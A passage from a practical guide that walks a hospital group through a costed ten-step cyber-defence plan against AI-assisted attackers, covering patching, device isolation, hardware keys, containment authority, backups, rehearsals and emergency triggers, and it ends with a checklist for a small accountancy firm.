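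A four-hour trial will catch a patch that crashes, but probably not one that contains hidden malicious code, as the M.E.Doc updates did before NotPetya. The group therefore installs updates at full speed only if they are security fixes for exposed services. Other updates wait a week in case somebody else discovers a problem. The group also limits what each supplier's software can reach, because it has no dependable way to recognise a malicious update in a day.

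### Step 5: Isolate the devices that cannot be patched

The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities". The NCSC wants organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor and, until they do, to assume that someone may already have broken into it. But replacing 20 scanners and analysers could cost the hospital group millions. CSIS acknowledges that old control systems need expensive, individual solutions, and proposes public money to help pay for them.

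The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* summarises the joint guidance from July as four steps, in order: identifying the critical systems, grouping them by importance and trust, mapping their connections, and building points at which staff can separate them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) adds that isolation can contain an attack in progress and allow staff to rebuild affected systems safely.

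Before the work, any of the group's 4,000 computers can connect to any of the 20 devices, which makes 80,000 possible paths. Afterwards, each device can exchange data with only one maintenance workstation and either the image archive or the results system, so 40 paths remain. The team also divides the devices into five sets of four, so an intruder who takes over one device can directly reach three others instead of 19.

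The team maps the connections and finds that manufacturers have permanent remote access to three of the devices. It replaces this access with connections that a hospital engineer opens for each session. If each manufacturer needs two hours a month, each connection is open 0.3 per cent of the time. An attacker could still get in during those two hours, so the engineer watches the session and closes the connection afterwards.

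A 15-year-old scanner cannot perform the identity checks that Anthropic prefers to segmentation, but the team can put a small, up-to-date gateway in front of it to perform them. The gateway will then need patches too. At each site, the team also labels the cable to unplug to disconnect the devices completely, and tells the radiographers when to unplug it.

### Step 6: Bind logins to hardware and shorten credentials

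The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and ordinary multi-factor authentication elsewhere, with priority for administrators and remote access. A passkey is a login that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. Anthropic goes further and recommends letting staff into sensitive systems only from devices the organisation manages, so that a stolen login won't work on the thief's own computer. Singapore and New Zealand also recommend disabling unused accounts, which is cheaper.

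The group buys two hardware keys, at £25 each, for each of the 600 people who administer systems or work remotely. This costs £30,000, compared with £200,000 for all 4,000 staff. Most other staff can use passkeys on the phones or laptops they already have. Nurses who share a ward computer need a faster way to log in, so they tap a badge and enter a PIN. The shared computer can reach only the systems the ward uses.

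Staff will lose keys and phones, and an attacker could impersonate one of them by phone and persuade the help desk to grant access. If one in 20 people needs a reset each year, the group has about 200 resets, or four a week. At that rate, a manager at each hospital can check identities in person.

The group also finds that 14 programs use the same password to read laboratory results, and that it has not changed in six years. Anthropic advises starting with the most widely shared credential, so the group gives each program its own token. Each token lasts an hour and allows only the task that program performs.

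However, short-lived tokens can conflict with isolation. If a cloud service issues them, every program in the hospital will lose access within an hour after staff cut the internet connection. The team therefore installs a local issuer for the vital systems and keeps two emergency administrator logins in a safe at each hospital. Any use of these logins sets off an alarm.

### Step 7: Agree who may cut off systems at once

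Anthropic advises organisations to decide in advance who can take a service offline, replace a credential or block a connection, and how quickly. It considers a two-week approval process itself a security risk. Northdoor's *When the NCSC Says Act Now, Boards Should Listen* warns that staff cannot improvise complex measures under pressure. Normal working hours cover only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an attack will most likely come when the managers who could approve a shutdown are at home.

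The sources differ on how much to automate. Singapore's agency recommends automating password resets and account lockouts, while Anthropic recommends that people make containment decisions and leave evidence-gathering and notes to AI. The hospital group divides decisions between people and automated systems according to how much harm a mistake could do.

| Action | Who may order it | Time allowed |
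|---|---|---|
| Cut off one office laptop or lock one account | Software, with a technician's review within an hour | 1 minute |
| Disconnect a clinic's computers | On-call technician, after phoning the nurse in charge | 10 minutes |
| Cut the whole group off from the internet | Security manager or one of two deputies | 15 minutes |
| Shut down the laboratory, pharmacy or records system | On-call executive and duty doctor together | 20 minutes |

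The software has no permission to touch any system on the list from step 2. If it wrongly cuts off 20 laptops a week for half an hour each, the group loses ten staff-hours, but half an hour without the blood results system might force doctors in all four hospitals to treat patients without knowing their potassium or clotting levels.

This caution gives an intruder more time. If software detects the intruder after 30 minutes and people need another 20 to decide, the intruder has 50 minutes inside the laboratory's network, still well short of the five hours the team allows for a complete takeover. But an alert at 6 p.m. that waited until 8 a.m. would give the intruder 14 hours.

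The duty doctor may refuse to authorise a shutdown, and could be right to do so during a major emergency. The team gives the doctor a middle option of leaving the laboratory running but disconnected from everything else. Staff then deliver results by hand, using the laboratory's 12-hour fallback.

### Step 8: Keep offline backups and time a full restore

The advice on backups is uneven. The NCSC asks for tested backups, and the Five Eyes agencies ask for fast recovery. The April advice from Anthropic, Singapore and New Zealand does not mention backups, perhaps because it concentrates on models that find flaws. This would be a serious omission for a hospital, which may have only its backups to rely on if every other control fails.

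The group makes offline copies of its data, directory and network equipment settings. It keeps weekly copies for three months. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days. If those victims had kept only one week of copies, at least half would have had none from before the break-in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to rebuild systems from backups and rehearse shutting down and restarting, not just write a plan. The guidance divides recovery into three stages: gaining control in the first hours and days, returning to "minimum viable operations", and rebuilding fully. The middle stage matters most to the hospital group, because the group's fallbacks will run out before a full rebuild is finished.

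The team measures this with a practice restore on spare machines. Restoring the directory takes 12 hours. Staff can then restore five servers every three hours, so all 300 would take another 180 hours, or seven and a half days. The 40 servers that support the services on the list would take 24 hours, so the group could reach minimum operations after 36 hours.

That is soon enough for the emergency department, which can work on paper for three days. The laboratory's fallback lasts only 12 hours, and its servers will take at least 15 hours to restore even if they are in the first batch. The group would not have found this three-hour gap by checking only that its backups existed. It buys two standalone computers that can label samples and print results without the directory. This costs much less than speeding up the whole restore.

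### Step 9: Rehearse several incidents in one week

Anthropic recommends a discussion exercise with five incidents in the same week, because attackers with AI can attack more often. The NCSC prefers realistic simulations to discussions, and NCSC-NZ suggests leaders ask for the results of the last exercise.

The hospital group's five incidents are a stolen administrator's login, an urgent patch for all 30 exposed services, a break-in at a payroll supplier, ransomware in one hospital and a false alarm in the laboratory. If each takes nine person-days, the team needs 45 person-days in a week but has only 30, so the managers must decide which incidents can wait. They find that the payroll break-in can wait, the patch cannot, and two incidents depend on the same network engineer.

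An outside response firm could fill the 15-person-day gap, and the NCSC recommends using one it has vetted. But a wave of attacks would affect the firm's other clients at the same time, so the group pays for a guaranteed number of hours and checks how many other hospitals have bought the same guarantee.

Most of the exercise is on paper, but the team also disconnects one outpatient clinic for two hours on a quiet afternoon. The group warns patients about the inconvenience in advance. The test shows whether the printed lists are up to date and whether staff can find the phone numbers without their computers.

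### Step 10: Set events that trigger emergency measures

A trigger saves time only if the measures it sets off are ready. The NCSC warns, in guidance reproduced by ASPG (2022), that an organisation probably cannot make widespread changes quickly when the threat changes. The team therefore lists only measures it has prepared in the other steps. In its summary of the isolation guidance, OPSWAT recommends setting separate thresholds for partial and full isolation.

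None of the Singaporean, New Zealand or Five Eyes advice includes model theft as such an event, so the team writes its own list.

| Event | Emergency measures | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or government agency confirms that someone has stolen a restricted model's weights | Close the 12 least necessary of the 30 exposed services for two weeks; staff the security desk at night; finish any work left from steps 4 to 8 | Services reopen one at a time after review; night cover stays until the work is finished |
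| Independent tests show that an open-weight model can take over a hardened network | Staff the desk at night and finish the same work, with services left open | When the work is finished |
| Attackers use an unpatched flaw in one of the 30 services | Take that service offline within an hour | After the patch and a search for intruders |
| Ransomware hits a supplier or neighbouring hospital | Cut the connection to it and replace shared logins | When it can show that it has rebuilt its systems |
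| An intruder gains administrator rights | Isolate that hospital, then the whole group if a second site shows signs of intrusion | After staff have rebuilt the directory |

Stolen weights cannot be recovered, so if the group went back to normal after two weeks, it would face the same attacker with the same weaknesses. The two weeks are useful mainly for finishing work that would otherwise take months. A leak through a hosted account calls for a smaller response because the developer can close the account.

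The team requires confirmation because closing 12 services for two weeks deprives patients and staff of 168 service-days of use, and after a few mistaken closures the board would stop agreeing to them. Waiting for confirmation means acting late, or never if the theft stays secret, so the group completes the first eight steps whether or not any trigger occurs.

### What the steps cost

The table ranks the steps by their first-year cost, at £500 for a day of staff time.

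| Step | Staff-days | Purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the attacker | 4 | – | £2,000 |
| 10. Set triggers | 6 | – | £3,000 |
| 3. Mark the controls | 10 | – | £5,000 |
| 2. List vital services | 20 | – | £10,000 |
| 9. Rehearse | 40 | – | £20,000 |
| 7. Agree who may cut off systems | 10 | £30,000 for on-call pay | £35,000 |
| 6. Hardware keys and short-lived tokens | 30 | £30,000 | £45,000 |
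| 4. Remove exposure and patch within a day | 60 | £50,000 for tools and overtime | £80,000 |
| 8. Offline backups and a timed restore | 40 | £70,000 | £90,000 |
| 5. Isolate 20 devices | Contractors | £8,000 a device | £160,000 |

The full plan would cost £450,000, which is £100,000 more than the group has. The nine steps other than isolation cost £290,000, and the remaining £60,000 pays for isolating seven devices. The team chooses the seven that emergency care depends on most. It disconnects four rarely used devices from the network, and adds a rule to an existing firewall to block office computers from reaching the last nine. The rule is weaker than isolation because the nine can still reach one another and many of the hospital's servers.

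Staff time is as limited as money. Six people working half-time on the plan have 180 working days before 1 March, and the nine steps need 220. Postponing the 40-day rehearsal makes the rest fit exactly, but leaves no allowance for Christmas or illness, so some of the work will be late. The team therefore gives priority to four tasks: agreeing who may cut off systems, making an offline copy of the directory, issuing keys to administrators, and closing the test servers. It could finish these in the first month, and each is useful without the others.

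The board may reasonably ask whether a hospital should spend this money on patients instead. If a serious attack would cost £10 million, the first year's £346,000 pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by about 3.5 percentage points, but nobody can measure that reduction in advance. The spending is easiest to justify for the cheap steps and for backups, which also help after a fire or a failed update, and hardest to justify for isolating a twentieth device.

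### A firm with ten people

A ten-person accountancy firm has no security team and doesn't need a table of containment powers. The first three items below come from Anthropic's separate advice for such firms, and the other three come from the hospital group's plan.

- Turn on automatic updates for every computer, phone, browser and router. Anthropic considers this the most effective single action.
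- Let a large provider run email, file storage and accounts software. CSIS expects small firms on cloud servers to get the same standard of defence as large companies, though the connection to those servers remains a weak point.
- Use passkeys or hardware keys for every account that accepts them. Two keys each for ten people cost £500 at the hospital group's price.
- Close any connection that lets people control an office computer or the router from the internet.
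- Copy the firm's files, including those in the cloud, to one of two external drives each week, and unplug it afterwards. Every three months, open some files from it on a different computer.
- Keep a sheet of paper with the phone numbers of the bank, the insurer, the IT supplier and the main clients.

An automatic update could be malicious, and the firm has nobody to test updates before they install. It should accept that risk, because it would be much more likely to forget a manual update than to receive a malicious one. Alternating between two backup drives reduces the potential damage, because if a bad update erases the drive that is plugged in, the other still holds last week's files.
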